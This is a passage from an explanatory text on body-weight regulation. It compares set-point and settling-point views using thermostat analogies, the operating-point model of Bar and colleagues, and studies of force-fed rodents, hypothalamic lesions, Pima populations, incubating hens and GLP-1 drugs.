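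Hall fitted the same model to treatments that act on appetite. The gain was 48 or 49 for the weight-loss drugs tirzepatide and semaglutide, and 58 for gastric bypass surgery. A lower gain also means a later plateau, because a weaker response takes longer to offset the push. That may be why people on these treatments keep losing weight well into the second year, whereas dieters usually stop within the first.

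### Letting go after a forced change

Active compensation can also appear after a push ends. Regaining lost weight isn't enough to show it, because the imaginary dieter in the first section did that without ever eating more than before. The experiment is therefore to force an animal's weight up or down, let it eat freely, and check whether it eats more than normal after a loss, or less than normal after a gain, before its intake settles.

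Harris, Kasser and Martin (1986), in *Dynamics of recovery of body composition after overfeeding, food restriction or starvation*, fed female rats through a stomach tube so they could not choose how much to eat. Some received 160% of normal intake, some 100% and some 40%. After 20 days, the overfed rats had gained 43 g of fat and 7 g of protein, and the underfed rats had lost 28 g of fat and 11 g of protein. These are large changes for rats that weighed about 220 g at the start.

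Once they could eat freely, the overfed rats ate less than normal and lost weight, and the underfed rats ate more than normal and gained weight. In *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism*, Bar, Karin and colleagues (2023) used these data to draw a graph relating fat to food intake. They compared each group with the rats that had received 100% by tube, which removed the adverse effect of the tube feeding itself, visible even in rats given a normal amount. The overfed rats still ate less than normal and the underfed rats more, and their intake moved back towards normal as their fat did.

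This result does not depend on an estimate of the leak rate. If compensation had been only passive, the rats would have returned to their normal intake immediately, and their changed energy needs would have restored their weight. An underfed animal might overeat briefly to fill its gut, but that would not explain eating that stays high and declines as fat returns.

The overfed rats soon lost the extra protein, but after 44 days of free feeding they still had significantly more fat than normal. The underfed rats regained their fat long before their protein, while rats that had lost the same 50 g by starvation regained protein first. Harris and colleagues concluded that separate mechanisms might regulate the two tissues. The rats adjusted their eating, but the experiment doesn't show which of these quantities they were responding to.

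Lund, Ranea-Robles and colleagues (2024), in *Protection against overfeeding-induced weight gain is preserved in obesity*, ran a similar experiment on male mice and tracked their voluntary eating throughout. For 14 days they infused a liquid diet into the stomachs of lean mice, enough for a 50% energy surplus. From the fifth day, the mice ate nothing voluntarily. They could not cut their intake any further, so they kept gaining weight and ended up about 28% heavier. When the infusions stopped, their appetite stayed low for several days and took a week to recover, by which time their weight had returned to its starting level. Control mice that received the same volume of water ate normally, which rules out a full stomach as the explanation. Mice that were already obese from a high-fat diet responded similarly and lost the extra weight in six days.

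Leptin, a hormone made by fat cells, rose during overfeeding. Blood samples taken during the recovery showed that it was back to its usual level three or four days after the infusions ended. The mice were still eating less than normal then, so something else must have kept their appetite low after that. The overfed mice also took in more energy than the controls over the whole experiment but finished at their original weight, so they must have burned or excreted the difference. Some of this was passive, because a heavier body burns more energy anyway. Lund and colleagues did not measure heat production, which would have shown how much.

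## What happens when the environment changes?

The force-fed rats and mice went back to the same cages and food, so only their eating showed active compensation. When the environment changes permanently, the resting level is also evidence.

Both the stove room and the thermostat room recover from a push, such as opening a window for ten minutes. A lasting drop of 10 degrees outdoors changes an environmental parameter, and the thermostat room then stays 9 degrees warmer than the stove room for as long as the cold lasts. Any room with a constant supply of heat, or none, falls by the full 10 degrees however thick its walls are, so the observer doesn't need to time the change or know the leak rate. This includes the draughty shed, which looked like a thermostat room when a cooling unit removed heat from it.

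A permanent push is hard to distinguish from a changed environment. In a room with a leak rate of 1, a cooling unit that removes 9 units of heat an hour has the same effect as weather 9 degrees colder. The main difference is that the cooling unit's effect depends on how quickly heat leaks through the walls.

Body weight has no parameter as convenient as outdoor temperature, so nobody can predict how far a passive body's weight would move if its food became tastier. A new environment can also change an animal's appetite, not just its energy losses, as though cold weather had turned the dial on the thermostat. Researchers therefore have to track both the level and the effort, and Bar and colleagues worked out what the different combinations mean.

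### Two lines and the point where they cross

Their model splits the feedback loop into two halves. For the first half, the experimenter fixes an animal's daily food and waits until its fat stops changing. Repeating this with different rations gives the *diet line*, the steady level of fat for each intake. In symbols, fat *F* changes at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *cu* − *b* − *gF*

where *u* is the food eaten per day, *c* is the fat that each gram of food provides, *b* is what the rest of the body uses up, including for movement, and *g* is the cost of maintaining each unit of fat. Fat stops changing at

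*F* = (*cu* − *b*)/*g*

so the line rises: more food means more fat. This half of the loop is as passive as the lake.

For the second half, the experimenter takes an animal with a given amount of fat and lets it eat as much as it wants for a day. Repeating this at different levels of fat gives the *appetite line*. The line slopes downwards if fat suppresses eating, an effect Bar and colleagues attribute mainly to leptin. Their rules require only that one line rises and the other falls.

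When an animal feeds freely, its fat is stable only where the two lines cross, at the model's *operating point*. With more fat than that, the animal eats less than it needs to maintain the fat and gets thinner. With less fat, it eats more than it needs and gets fatter.

Bar and colleagues drew both lines from the tube-feeding experiment by Harris and colleagues. Each of the three rations gave one point on the diet line, and the rats' recovery gave 39 points on the appetite line. The three diet points lie close to a straight line, but treating them as steady levels assumes that the rats' fat had stopped changing within 20 days.

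### Where the two rules come from

A heated room can be described by the same two lines. One shows the temperature at which the room settles for each rate of heating, and the other shows how fast the thermostat heats the room at each temperature. With a leak rate of 1, a gain of 9, the dial at 20 degrees and 0 degrees outside, the lines cross at 18 degrees and a heating rate of 18 units.

Suppose the outdoor temperature falls to −10. This moves the first line but not the thermostat's, so the new resting point is elsewhere on the thermostat's line. Since that line slopes downwards, a lower temperature means more heating. The room ends up at 17 degrees with 27 units of heat. The heating rises gradually because the heater responds only to the room's temperature, which takes time to fall.

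If the weather stays the same but the dial is turned from 20 to 22, temperature and heating both rise, to 19.8 degrees and 19.8 units. The new resting point is still on the same rising line because the walls haven't changed. The room is at 18 when the dial turns, so the heater immediately jumps to 9 × (22 − 18) = 36 units, then falls to 19.8 as the room warms.

An animal's eating can change within a day, while its fat may take a week or more to follow. A change in energy balance, such as more exercise, should therefore move fat and food intake in opposite directions, and intake should reach its new level without overshooting. A change in how much the animal wants to eat at a given level of fat should move both in the same direction, and intake should overshoot its new level.

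### How the rodent experiments fit

Bar and colleagues collected 90 interventions from 67 publications on rodents. The main groups look like this:

| Change | Line that moves | Body fat | Food eaten | Overshoot in eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, cold or excess thyroid hormone | Diet | Falls | Rises | None |
| Return from cold to room temperature, or too little thyroid hormone | Diet | Rises | Falls | Not listed |
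| Blocking leptin or related signals | Appetite | Rises | Rises | Upwards |
| Stimulating leptin or related signals | Appetite | Falls | Falls | Downwards |
| Fibre and other filling nutrients | Appetite | Falls | Falls | Downwards |
| Gastric bypass | Appetite | Falls | Falls | Not listed |
| More varied food with the same energy per gram | Appetite | Rises | Rises | Upwards |

The reported exceptions concern the time course, not the final direction. Leptin, beta-glucan (a fibre) and the gut hormone oxyntomodulin each reduced intake and weight in one experiment, but intake did not first dip below its final level as expected. Melanin-concentrating hormone, which stimulates appetite, raised both without an overshoot. In three experiments, rats with a running wheel ate less at first but eventually ate more. Running may temporarily suppress appetite, which would briefly move the second line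 as well.

The agreement is impressive, but it depends on deciding, before looking at the result, which line an intervention moves. This is easy for cold, which clearly increases energy use, but harder for oestrogen. In female rats without ovaries, oestrogen lowers fat, while food intake dips and then returns almost to its earlier level. Neither rule predicts this, so Bar and colleagues conclude that oestrogen moves both lines. They cite separate experiments in which it reduced appetite and raised energy expenditure. Without such evidence, the explanation would be worth little, because two lines that are both free to move can cross anywhere.

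### What the rules can diagnose

We can use the rules to tell which half of the loop has changed. A patient with an overactive thyroid loses weight despite a larger appetite, which suggests that the diet line has moved. The SGLT2 inhibitors in the previous section also move the diet line, and the increase in eating estimated with the models matches the first rule's prediction.

The two kinds of change provide different evidence of active compensation. A passive animal moved to a colder cage would lose fat and keep eating the same amount. An animal that eats more is making an extra effort. The timing matters because cold might also stimulate appetite directly, as Brobeck believed. A direct effect would raise food intake at once, whereas a response to fat loss would begin only after the animal had lost fat. Food intake rose gradually in the rodent experiments, which favours a response to fat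 loss.

The evidence for regulation is an overshoot, in which food intake first rises well above the level where it settles. A joint rise in fat and food intake isn't enough alone, since more rain also makes a lake deeper. If someone turns the constant stove up from 18 to 27 units, the room warms to 27 degrees and the stove stays at 27 units. In the thermostat room, turning the dial raised the heating by 18 units at first but by only 1.8 in the end, so 90% of the initial rise disappeared. This is the same 90% as the share of a cold spell that the thermostat cancelled, and here an observer can calculate it from the heating record alone.

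Together, the two experiments also give the gain and the leak rate separately. In the cold spell, heating rose by 9 units while the temperature fell by 1 degree, which gives a gain of 9. After the dial was turned, heating and temperature both rose by 1.8, which gives a leak rate of 1. An experimenter could do the same with animals, provided each intervention moved only one line. But an overshoot can have other causes. For example, rats may tire of a new flavour, or a drug may lose its effect.

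Bar and colleagues propose an experiment that could refute their model. Researchers would bring two groups of animals to the same lower level of fat, one by moving them into the cold and the other by giving them a drug that mimics leptin. If the model is right, food intake in the first group should rise steadily to a high level. In the second group, it should dip sharply and then partly recover, ending below where it began.

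### Food that moves both lines

Changes of diet are harder to classify because the result depends on how we measure intake. On high-fat food, rodents get fatter and take in more calories, but they eat fewer grams. If we measure intake in calories, it rises with body fat, and the appetite line seems to have moved. If we measure it in grams, body fat rises while intake falls, and the diet line seems to have moved.

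Bar and colleagues prefer to measure food in grams, because a gram of fatty food supports more body fat than a gram of ordinary feed, which moves the diet line. Their reasoning is sensible, but they chose the unit partly because it made the results fit. The results for protein are easier to interpret, because rodents on a high-protein diet eat less by either measure and have less fat, which suggests a change in appetite.

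By contrast, rats given diluted food eat more of it and keep their normal weight, according to *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain*. The effort (eating) changes a lot while the level (weight) hardly changes, as in a room with a good thermostat.

By contrast, Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, reject the set point and favour a settling point, based on mice that switched between high-fat and low-fat diets. The diets had the same ingredients in different proportions. The mice adjusted how much they ate, but not enough to keep their weight steady, and their weight and hormone levels came to depend on the last diet they received.

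The results count against a perfectly defended weight and against the idea that a fatty diet permanently raises the target, but they do not rule out weaker regulation. The temperature of a room with a thermostat also changes with the weather and returns to its old level when the earlier weather returns. The mice partly adjusted how much they ate, which could be active compensation, but they may have been responding to the energy in each meal rather than to their body fat.

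### Why a crossing is not a fixed target

Every system in this section has a crossing point, including the stove room, where the heating line is flat. A downward slope in the appetite line is evidence of active compensation, but the crossing point need not be a target. For example, the thermostat room settles at 18 degrees with its dial at 20. Better insulation moves the crossing point closer to 20 without any change to the dial.

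Bar and colleagues avoid calling the crossing a set point or a settling point, because their model combines regulated eating with a passive energy balance. But they say in their discussion that the model allows an "adjustable set point", and Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues list it among the models with a predetermined adult weight. The equations don't require a set point for body fat. If appetite responds very steeply to leptin, leptin in the model returns to the same concentration after a change in exercise or diet, as long as leptin sensitivity stays the same and eating has not reached its maximum. Body fat still settles at a new level.

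The same two lines appear in a more detailed mouse model by Tam, Fukumura and Jain. They built one version with an explicit set point and one without, and Bar and colleagues derived the lines from the version without. *Obesity* (Speakman and Elmquist, 2022) adds that Tam and colleagues concluded from the responses of real mice that no set point controlled the animals' fat. Someone could still call each new crossing a new set point, but then no change in fat level could count as evidence against a set point.

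### Pima people in Mexico and Arizona

The Pima, an Indigenous people of Arizona and northern Mexico, are a well-known human example of a level that moves with the environment. *Effects of a traditional lifestyle on obesity in Pima Indians* (Ravussin, Valencia and colleagues, 1994) compared each of 35 adults in a remote mountain area of Mexico with ten Pima in Arizona. The two groups' ancestors had separated 700 to 1,000 years earlier. Average BMI was 24.9 in Mexico and 33.4 in Arizona.

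The Mexican group farmed by hand and had no running water or electricity at home. *High-Risk Populations* (Schulz and Chaudhari, 2015) reports that fat supplied about a quarter of the energy in the group's diet, while in Arizona it had risen to more than 40%. In a later, larger survey, Mexican men did about 2.5 times as much moderate to heavy physical activity as men in Arizona, and Mexican women did seven times as much as women in Arizona. Genetic tests in that survey indicated that the two populations were closely related.

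Comparing people in one place over time avoids most of the remaining doubt about ancestry. Between 1995 and 2010, the Mexican village of Maycoba gained paved roads, piped water, electricity and shops. Esparza-Romero, Valencia and colleagues (2015) found in *Environmentally Driven Increases in Type 2 Diabetes and Obesity in Pima Indians* that obesity over that period doubled among Pima adults in the area, from 13.2% to 26.6%, and rose from 19.4% to 32.1% among their non-Pima neighbours.

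Supporters of the settling point say this is what a passive balance looks like. Keijer and colleagues cite weight differences between societies, and the weight people gain when they migrate to richer ones, as evidence against a fixed set point. A difference of 8.5 BMI points would be hard to reconcile with a set point that biology fixed at one weight.

Others emphasize that people respond differently to the same environment. Ravussin and Bogardus (2000), in *Energy balance and weight regulation*, attribute weight differences between populations largely to the environment, but those within a population mostly to genes. In studies of twins who grew up apart, genes accounted for about two thirds of the variation in BMI. The twins lived in developed countries with fairly similar environments, which may inflate that share. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues note that BMI ranged from about 16 to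 36 among the Mexican Pima but from about 16 to 70 among those in the United States. They conclude that a richer environment makes some people much heavier and leaves others lean.

The ranges exaggerate the contrast, because the Arizona sample was ten times larger and so was likely to include more extreme people. But the standard deviation, which does not grow with sample size in this way, was also much larger in Arizona (7.5, against 4.0). Just as the five rooms in the earlier table had the same temperature until the weather turned cold, people with different strengths of regulation could have similar weights in one environment and very different weights in another. The same could happen without any regulation, if the new environment increased some people's food intake more than others'.

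A change in average weight does not settle the question either. A room might cool by 10 degrees because it has a constant stove and the weather is 10 degrees colder, or because it has a good thermostat and the weather is 100 degrees colder. Nobody has a unit for how much richer Arizona's environment is than the Sierra Madre's, so nobody can calculate how much a passive body's weight would have changed. Müller and colleagues suggest that in affluent societies the environment and culture may override biological control of weight. But weights alone cannot show whether the environment has overridden that control or the control never existed.

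In the operating-point model, the question is instead which line moved. Less physical work would move the diet line and should leave people fatter but eating less. Tastier or more varied food would move the appetite line and should leave them fatter and eating more. Both changes probably happened. One clue is that among 70 pairs of people with the same percentage of body fat, the Mexican Pima had more leptin, so a given amount of fat might have suppressed their appetite more strongly. But in the model of Bar and colleagues, leptin also rises with recent food intake, so active people who eat more to maintain the same fat would have higher leptin even if their appetite line had not moved.

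The 2010 survey in Maycoba could not separate the two explanations. People with access to more modern goods, such as cars and refrigerators, had higher BMIs, but neither diet nor physical activity was significantly associated with BMI. The dietary data covered a single day for each person and were missing for a quarter of the participants. To look for an overshoot, researchers would have needed to measure how much people ate while the village was changing.

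## How can a target that moves be told from no target at all?

People tend to gain weight at college, after marrying and after moving from Asia to the West, and children who watch more television are fatter. A defender of the set point can say that each of these circumstances raises it, but if every change in weight counts as a new target, the theory predicts nothing. Speakman and colleagues reply that this defense makes the idea useless, because a target that shifts with marital status or viewing habits is not "set".

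The objection holds if the weight gain is the only evidence that the target shifted. But a thermostat still regulates temperature after someone turns the dial, and heating or cooling the room from its new setting will show this. *Rheostasis* (Mrosovsky, 1990) is named for this condition, in which the body resists departures from a level at any one moment, but the level changes over time. The test is to wait until the level has changed, push the variable above and below it, and see whether the body works against both pushes.

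Suppose three rooms with a leak rate of 1 have all cooled from 18 degrees to 17. In the first, someone turned a constant stove down from 18 units of heat to 17. In the second, someone turned a thermostat with a gain of 9 down from 20 to about 18.9. In the third, the thermostat stayed at 20, but the outdoor temperature fell from 0 to −10. Opening a window shows which room has the stove, because the stove keeps supplying 17 units while each thermostat adds 9 units for every degree its room loses.

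To tell which thermostat has a new setting, the observer has to compare each heater's output at the same temperature before and after the change. The window test can't show this, because both thermostats defend 17 degrees equally well. With its dial at 20, each heater supplied 27 units whenever the room was at 17 degrees. The heater in the cold spell still does, while the one with the lowered dial supplies only 17 units.

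### Returning to the weight due on the date

Some animals change weight on a schedule, which lets an experimenter predict the new level. A junglefowl hen, a wild relative of the domestic chicken, loses 10–15% of her weight while she sits on her eggs. She eats little even when food is within reach of the nest, although biologists used to blame the loss on the hardships of nesting. Chickens that are not incubating will work for food after losing 10% of their weight.

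In experiments that Mrosovsky describes, researchers took away incubating hens' food for six days and then returned it. The hens ate more than usual until they reached the weight that an undisturbed hen would have had by that day of incubation. If they had kept their old target and the eggs had merely distracted them from eating, they should have gone on eating little or, if hunger had finally overcome the distraction, eaten their way back to their weight before incubation. Results were similar early and late in incubation, so the defended weight was falling as the days passed.

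Hens also spent more time away from the nest after two or three days without food, presumably looking for food, and abandoned the eggs if the deprivation lasted too long. So even a hen with a lowered target tries to regain weight when she falls below it.

The Svalbard ptarmigan, a grouse that lives about 80 degrees north, is often 30% fat in autumn and loses this fat over the winter. Captive birds do the same even with unlimited food. When researchers withheld food from some of them for about a week in December, the birds afterwards ate extra and caught up with the undeprived birds, which had also lost weight in the meantime. The same test in autumn showed that the birds defended a higher weight then. Hibernating mammals, including ground squirrels, also defend their weight throughout a yearly cycle of gaining and losing fat. In the hens and the ptarmigan, as in the tube-fed rats, the evidence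 of active compensation is the extra eating, not the regained weight.

White-crowned sparrows fatten before they migrate, and they appear to be following a rising target rather than having no target and eating as much as they can. Sparrows that had gone without food regained weight faster than undeprived sparrows normally gain it, so the undeprived birds could have fattened faster than they did.

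Almost all of these experiments pushed weight down. The missing half of the test would be to force-feed a hen in mid-incubation and see whether she then ate less than other incubating hens. For many other species, nobody had done either half when Mrosovsky wrote. Red deer stags lose weight in the rutting season even though grass is available, and some cichlid fish stop eating while they carry their young in their mouths. Mrosovsky lists these only as candidates, because an animal that ignores available food might have a lower target or might just be busy.

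Mrosovsky calls changes *programmed* if every member of a species goes through them at a certain stage of life, as with the hens, and *reactive* if they depend on events that may never happen. An effect of marriage on the target would be reactive, so the expected weight could not be predicted from the time of year or a person's age. To show that the target had risen, one would have to push married people's weight down without their noticing, as the SGLT2 inhibitors do, and find that they ate more than they had at that same weight when they were single. Without such a measurement, weight gain after a wedding could equally come from shared dinners and less exercise.

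Evolutionary theory gives some reason to expect targets that move. Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, modelled an animal that can rest safely or look for food and risk meeting a predator. The animal does best if it forages when its reserves are below a certain level and rests when they are above it. More dangerous foraging lowers that level. More plentiful food can raise or lower it, depending on how the supply varies. Because the model allows either direction, it does little to explain why richer surroundings make people heavier.

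### Finding the target from the effort

Pregnancy provides an unusually complete test because researchers have pushed the concentration of blood plasma both up and down. A pregnant woman's plasma is more dilute than usual, by about 10 milliosmoles of dissolved particles per kilogram from a normal value of around 290. The same happens in rats. This could mean that the system has failed, since antidiuretic hormone makes the kidneys retain water and perhaps a pregnant animal can't shut it off.

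Injections of salt solution show that the hormone response is intact in pregnant rats but has moved to a lower range of plasma concentrations. When researchers diluted the rats' plasma further, the hormone fell to levels as low as in rats that had never been pregnant. When they made the plasma more concentrated, the hormone rose. The concentration at which the rats start to drink had also fallen. Pregnant rats do drink more, but not enough to overwhelm their kidneys, so the extra drinking doesn't explain the dilution.

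For body weight, hoarding can serve as the measure of effort. Rats on short rations carry food back to their cages, and the amount they carry increases linearly as their weight falls further below its free-feeding level. The steepness of this line corresponds to the gain, and the weight at which hoarding would reach zero estimates the target. On average, the estimate is within 5% of the rats' free-feeding weight, although individuals can differ by as much as 13%.

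Female rats eat less and weigh less at oestrus, the fertile phase of a cycle lasting only a few days. The cycle is too short to starve the rats and let them recover, but hoarding tests are quick enough to fit within it. The line relating hoarding to body weight is about as steep at oestrus as at the opposite phase, but it reaches zero at a lower weight. A lowered target with an unchanged gain should produce this pattern. The method is imperfect, because some freely fed females hoard a little even at oestrus, when they are presumably not underweight.

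Oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, probably causes the shift. Rats without ovaries hoard more until they reach a higher weight, and oestradiol reverses both changes. But if experimenters keep these rats thin, oestradiol does not reduce their eating. Mrosovsky takes this as further evidence of a lowered target, since a rat that is already light has no excess weight to lose.

This fits the straight lines less well. A thin rat with a high target should be hungry, and lowering the target should make it less hungry. Perhaps oestradiol suppresses eating only when a rat is above its target. Its effect may instead grow with weight, which would mean the hormone changes the gain too.

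### Fever and overheating

A child with influenza and a runner on a hot day may both have a temperature of 39°C, so a thermometer alone cannot distinguish them. While the fever is rising, the child shivers, feels cold and wants another blanket, because the body is working to raise its temperature towards a higher target. The runner sweats and looks for shade, because the target is unchanged and the body is working to cool down towards it.

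The contrast can fade once the fever levels off, because heat production and heat loss balance again and the child may stop shivering. Cooling both bodies to 38.5°C restores the contrast. The child's body starts to conserve or produce heat, while the runner's continues to shed it because 38.5°C is still well above the runner's target. When the fever breaks, the child's target drops, and the child begins to sweat at a temperature that had caused shivering a few hours earlier.

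The physiologist Michel Cabanac found a way to estimate the body's target temperature from what people find pleasant. People enjoy warm water on the hand when their body is too cold and cool water when it is too hot. At the onset of fever, water that would normally be uncomfortably hot becomes pleasant, just as it does after a chill. The body temperature at which someone's preference switches between warm and cool water therefore estimates the target.

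Cabanac and a colleague used the method to find out why women's temperature rises by about half a degree around ovulation. In the first half of the menstrual cycle, women with a body temperature below 37.2°C found 40°C water pleasant and 20°C water unpleasant, and above 37.2°C the ratings reversed. In the second half of the cycle, the estimated target was 37.6°C. Mrosovsky warns that ratings of pleasure depend partly on past experience and on how the experimenter asks, but the temperature at which women start to sweat shifts by a similar amount.

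### Rats fattened or starved before brain surgery

In the experiments that did most to establish a movable target for body weight, researchers damaged the hypothalamus. Rats with lesions around its ventromedial part overeat until their weight levels off at a new, obese plateau. Physiologists had concluded that this region was a "satiety centre" that restrained eating. If so, a rat should overeat after the operation no matter how fat it already is.

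Hoebel and Teitelbaum tested this in 1966 by fattening rats before giving them the lesion. Spies and Turner report in *Insulin hypoglycemia and hypothalamic hyperphagia* that insulin injections, which make rats hungry, had added 210 g over four months. After the lesion, these rats gained very little more. The operation seemed to have raised the target to about the weight they had already reached.

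Two weeks of insulin injections doubled the food intake of unoperated rats and added an average of 58 g. When the injections stopped, the rats ate little until their weight was normal again. Hoebel and Teitelbaum also force-fed lesioned rats beyond their obese plateau, and these rats then ate less than normal animals until they were back at the plateau. Kennedy's lesioned rats had already defended their weight in the other direction by overeating again after a period of forced slimming. Together, the two experiments on lesioned rats meet the test for a defended new level.

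Spies and Turner made ventromedial lesions of different sizes in rats and found that rats with more damage tended to settle at higher weights. The 20 rats in their analysis levelled off between 395 g and 670 g. These results do not show whether the lesions raised the target or weakened the gain. More damage might have weakened the restraint on eating, which would let weight rise closer to where the food alone would take it. Spies and Turner suspected that a rat with no ventromedial tissue left would gain weight all its life. If so, it would have no defended level in the range of weights it passed through.

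Trying to raise the rats' weight further could have helped decide between these explanations, since weakly regulated weight should rise more easily. Once the rats' weight had levelled off, Spies and Turner gave them insulin for ten days. The ten heaviest gained 8 to 13 g and the ten lightest 12 to 22 g, which seems to count against weaker regulation in the heaviest rats. But every rat received the same dose, so a 670 g rat got about 40% less insulin per gram of body weight than a 395 g one. Ten days was also too short to show where each rat's weight would have settled.

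Rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus, by contrast, stop eating and drinking, and die unless fed through a tube. Survivors gradually start to eat again. Von der Porten (1977), in *Some behavioral and metabolic effects of lateral hypothalamic lesions*, reviews two early explanations: the rats had lost either the motivation to eat or the ability to coordinate the movements of eating. Some rats that refused food would still press a lever to send liquid food into their stomachs, which suggested a problem with movement.

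Powley and Keesey proposed another explanation in 1970. The rats that recovered kept their weight at a constant percentage below that of intact rats, so they may have refused food because the lesion had lowered their target weight and they were above it. If so, a rat that was already thin at the time of the operation should have no reason to stop eating. Powley and Keesey starved some rats beforehand, and these rats overate for a time after the lesion. This is hard to explain if the lesion had destroyed either the motivation or the ability to eat.

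In *The influence of ovarian hormones on the recovery period* (1973), Harrell repeated the design with 36 female rats, half of them without ovaries. Before the lesion, Harrell brought groups of rats to about 80%, 100% or 120% of normal weight. The table shows how long the rats took to eat enough soft, tasty food to live on.

| Weight before the lesion | Ovaries intact | Ovaries removed |
|---|---|---|
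| 80% of normal | 0.33 days | 0.66 days |
| Normal | 3.8 days | 1.6 days |
| 120% of normal | 5.8 days | 3.0 days |

We would expect this order if the target had been lowered. Rats without ovaries grow heavier if they eat freely, and the overweight ones recovered about as quickly as intact rats of normal weight. Harrell inferred that the speed of recovery depends on how far a rat is from its own target, not on its weight as such. But the 36 rats were split into six groups, so finding no difference between two of the groups is weak evidence.

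The later weights are a greater difficulty. By the 35th day, the intact rats had returned to their old weight, except for the group Harrell had fattened. If the lesion lowered the intact rats' target at all, it did so only temporarily. Harrell points out that an earlier study of females found the same, whereas Powley and Keesey's males stayed thin.

Energy expenditure provides separate evidence. A rat that simply cannot eat should save energy, as starving animals do. Keesey, Corbett and colleagues (1984), in *Heat production and body weight changes following lateral hypothalamic lesions*, found that lesioned rats produced more heat than unlesioned rats deprived of food, and lost weight faster. Rats slimmed before the lesion produced less of this extra heat. Surgery may raise metabolism by itself (Von der Porten measured a 6.5% rise in both lesioned and control rats), but the slimmed rats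 had the same lesion, so surgery alone does not explain the difference. For a time, then, higher expenditure and lower appetite were both reducing the rats' weight.

Once the weight of rats with lateral hypothalamic lesions has settled, they are no longer pushed toward a lower weight. *Energy balance of rats with lateral hypothalamic lesions* reports that at their reduced weight, the rats eat and burn as much energy as expected for their smaller size. Mitchel and Keesey (1977), in *Defense of a lowered weight maintenance level by lateral hypothamically lesioned rats*, restricted and then refed such rats, and concluded that they defend the lower level. That level can also rise with age. Milam, Stern and colleagues (1980), in *Effect of lateral hypothalamic lesions on regulation of body weight and adiposity*, lesioned ten-week-old rats from an obese strain and lean rats of the same age. The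 two groups stayed at about 75% and 78% of the weight of their unlesioned counterparts until the experiment ended at 32 weeks.

The new level nevertheless depends on the food. Mufson and Wampler (1972), in *Weight regulation with palatable food and liquids in rats*, found that lesioned rats with enough water ate more highly palatable food than intact rats did and became heavier. A target fixed at a lower weight cannot explain that. Wirtshafter and Davis's settling-point model also fits the results on ordinary food. Geary explains that a lesion that strengthened the inhibitory feedback from body weight would lower the resting weight, and the rat would still correct departures from it in both directions. The experiments show that the rats' effort changed and still responded to weight, but not that the brain contains a number for weight that the lesion reduced.

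### Do GLP-1 drugs lower the target?

The same question arises for semaglutide and tirzepatide, which imitate the gut hormone GLP-1. They might lower the weight that appetite defends, or they might weaken the hunger that normally follows weight loss.

Weaker regulation alone is unlikely to explain why a drug lowers body weight. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its gain falls from 9 to 4, the room cools from 18 degrees to 16 when it is 0 degrees outside, but warms from 21 to 22 when it is 30 outside. A lower gain moves the temperature towards where it would settle without regulation. Where rich food is cheap and plentiful, body weight would presumably settle higher without regulation, so a drug that only lowered the gain should make most people heavier.

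A drug could both lower the target weight and weaken the feedback that defends it. In Hall's model of weight-loss plateaus, a treatment reduces appetite by a fixed amount at every weight, which has the same effect as lowering the target. The fitted gain, which measures the strength of the feedback, was also lower in people taking these drugs than in dieters. But the dieters were different people, and most of them were not obese, so the drugs may not have caused the difference.

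Brain chemistry doesn't settle the question either. The review *Evaluating the effectiveness and underlying mechanisms of incretin-based treatments for hypothalamic obesity* describes obese rats that ate less and lost weight during long treatment with an incretin-based drug. In a part of the hypothalamus that controls appetite, the drug reduced the production of two signals that stimulate eating and increased one that suppresses it. Dieting normally raises the two stimulating signals, so the treated rats' brains were not responding as they would to ordinary weight loss. This could mean that the target had fallen or that the brain's response to being below it had weakened.

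An experiment on rats could test whether a drug lowers the target weight or weakens the gain. Researchers would ration treated and untreated rats to hold them at several different weights, then let each rat eat freely for a day and plot its intake against its weight. If the drug only lowers the target, the treated rats' line should be lower but equally steep. If it weakens the gain, the line should be flatter. An overshoot in eating at the start of treatment would not distinguish the two effects, because either one alters appetite before weight has time to respond.

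In people, an SGLT2 inhibitor could supply the push. Suppose patients whose weight has levelled off on semaglutide take either the inhibitor or a placebo, without knowing which, and the inhibitor makes them lose another 360 kcal a day in their urine. On the earlier figures for canagliflozin, those taking it should eventually lose a further 2.8 kg if semaglutide has left the feedback gain unchanged, or 4.5 kg if it has halved it. The same patients would need the same test while off semaglutide, so that differences between people are not mistaken for effects of the drug.

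People who stop these drugs commonly regain much of the weight. As with the imaginary dieter, this regain shows active defence only if they at first eat more than they did before treatment. If their weight instead stops rising well below where it began, researchers could push it up and down from there to find out whether the treatment had permanently lowered the target.

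## What do the size and direction of a push reveal?

Researchers who give every patient the same drug, or starve every hen for six days, test only one size of push in one direction. The result may show that the system responds, but a push half as large might have produced no response, and a push the other way might have met much less resistance. Comparing pushes of different sizes in both directions can reveal where regulation begins, where it fails, and whether it is equally strong on both sides.

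### Four rooms and three pushes

Four rooms each have a leak rate of 1 and rest at 18 degrees while it is 0 outside. The first has a constant stove. The second has a thermostat with a gain of 9 that can heat and cool without limit. The third has the same thermostat, but its heater supplies at most 36 units and it cannot cool. The fourth has a constant stove, plus a heater that comes on only below 15 degrees and an air conditioner that comes on only above 21, both with a gain of 9. Between 15 and 21 degrees, no device in that room responds to the temperature, so this range is a *zone of indifference*.

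A hidden unit now adds or removes heat at a constant rate. The table shows how many degrees each room's temperature eventually rises or falls. In these examples, the rise and fall are the same size.

| Room | Push of 2 units | Push of 10 units | Push of 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant stove | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited thermostat | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Limited thermostat | 0.2 | 1 | 12 |
| Two boundaries | 2 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

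In the stove room and the room with the unlimited thermostat, the temperature shifts in proportion to the push. The limited thermostat cancels 90% of the two smaller pushes but only 60% of the largest, because its heater has reached its maximum or, when the push warms the room, has already switched off. Engineers call this *saturation*. In the room with two boundaries, the cancelled share rises with the size of the push, from zero to 63% and then 81%. Someone who tried only the smallest push would conclude that this room had no regulation.

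The response also depends on the starting level. If someone turns up the stove until the two-boundary room settles at 20.5 degrees, adding 10 units of heat warms the room by about 1.5 degrees, while removing 10 units cools it by about 6. The room seems to resist warming much more strongly than cooling, but only because it started near its upper boundary.

An animal's appetite line is flat without active regulation and slopes downwards with a single set point. With saturation, the sloping line would level off at both ends. With two boundaries, the line would be flat in the middle and slope only at the ends.

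### Body weight with two boundaries

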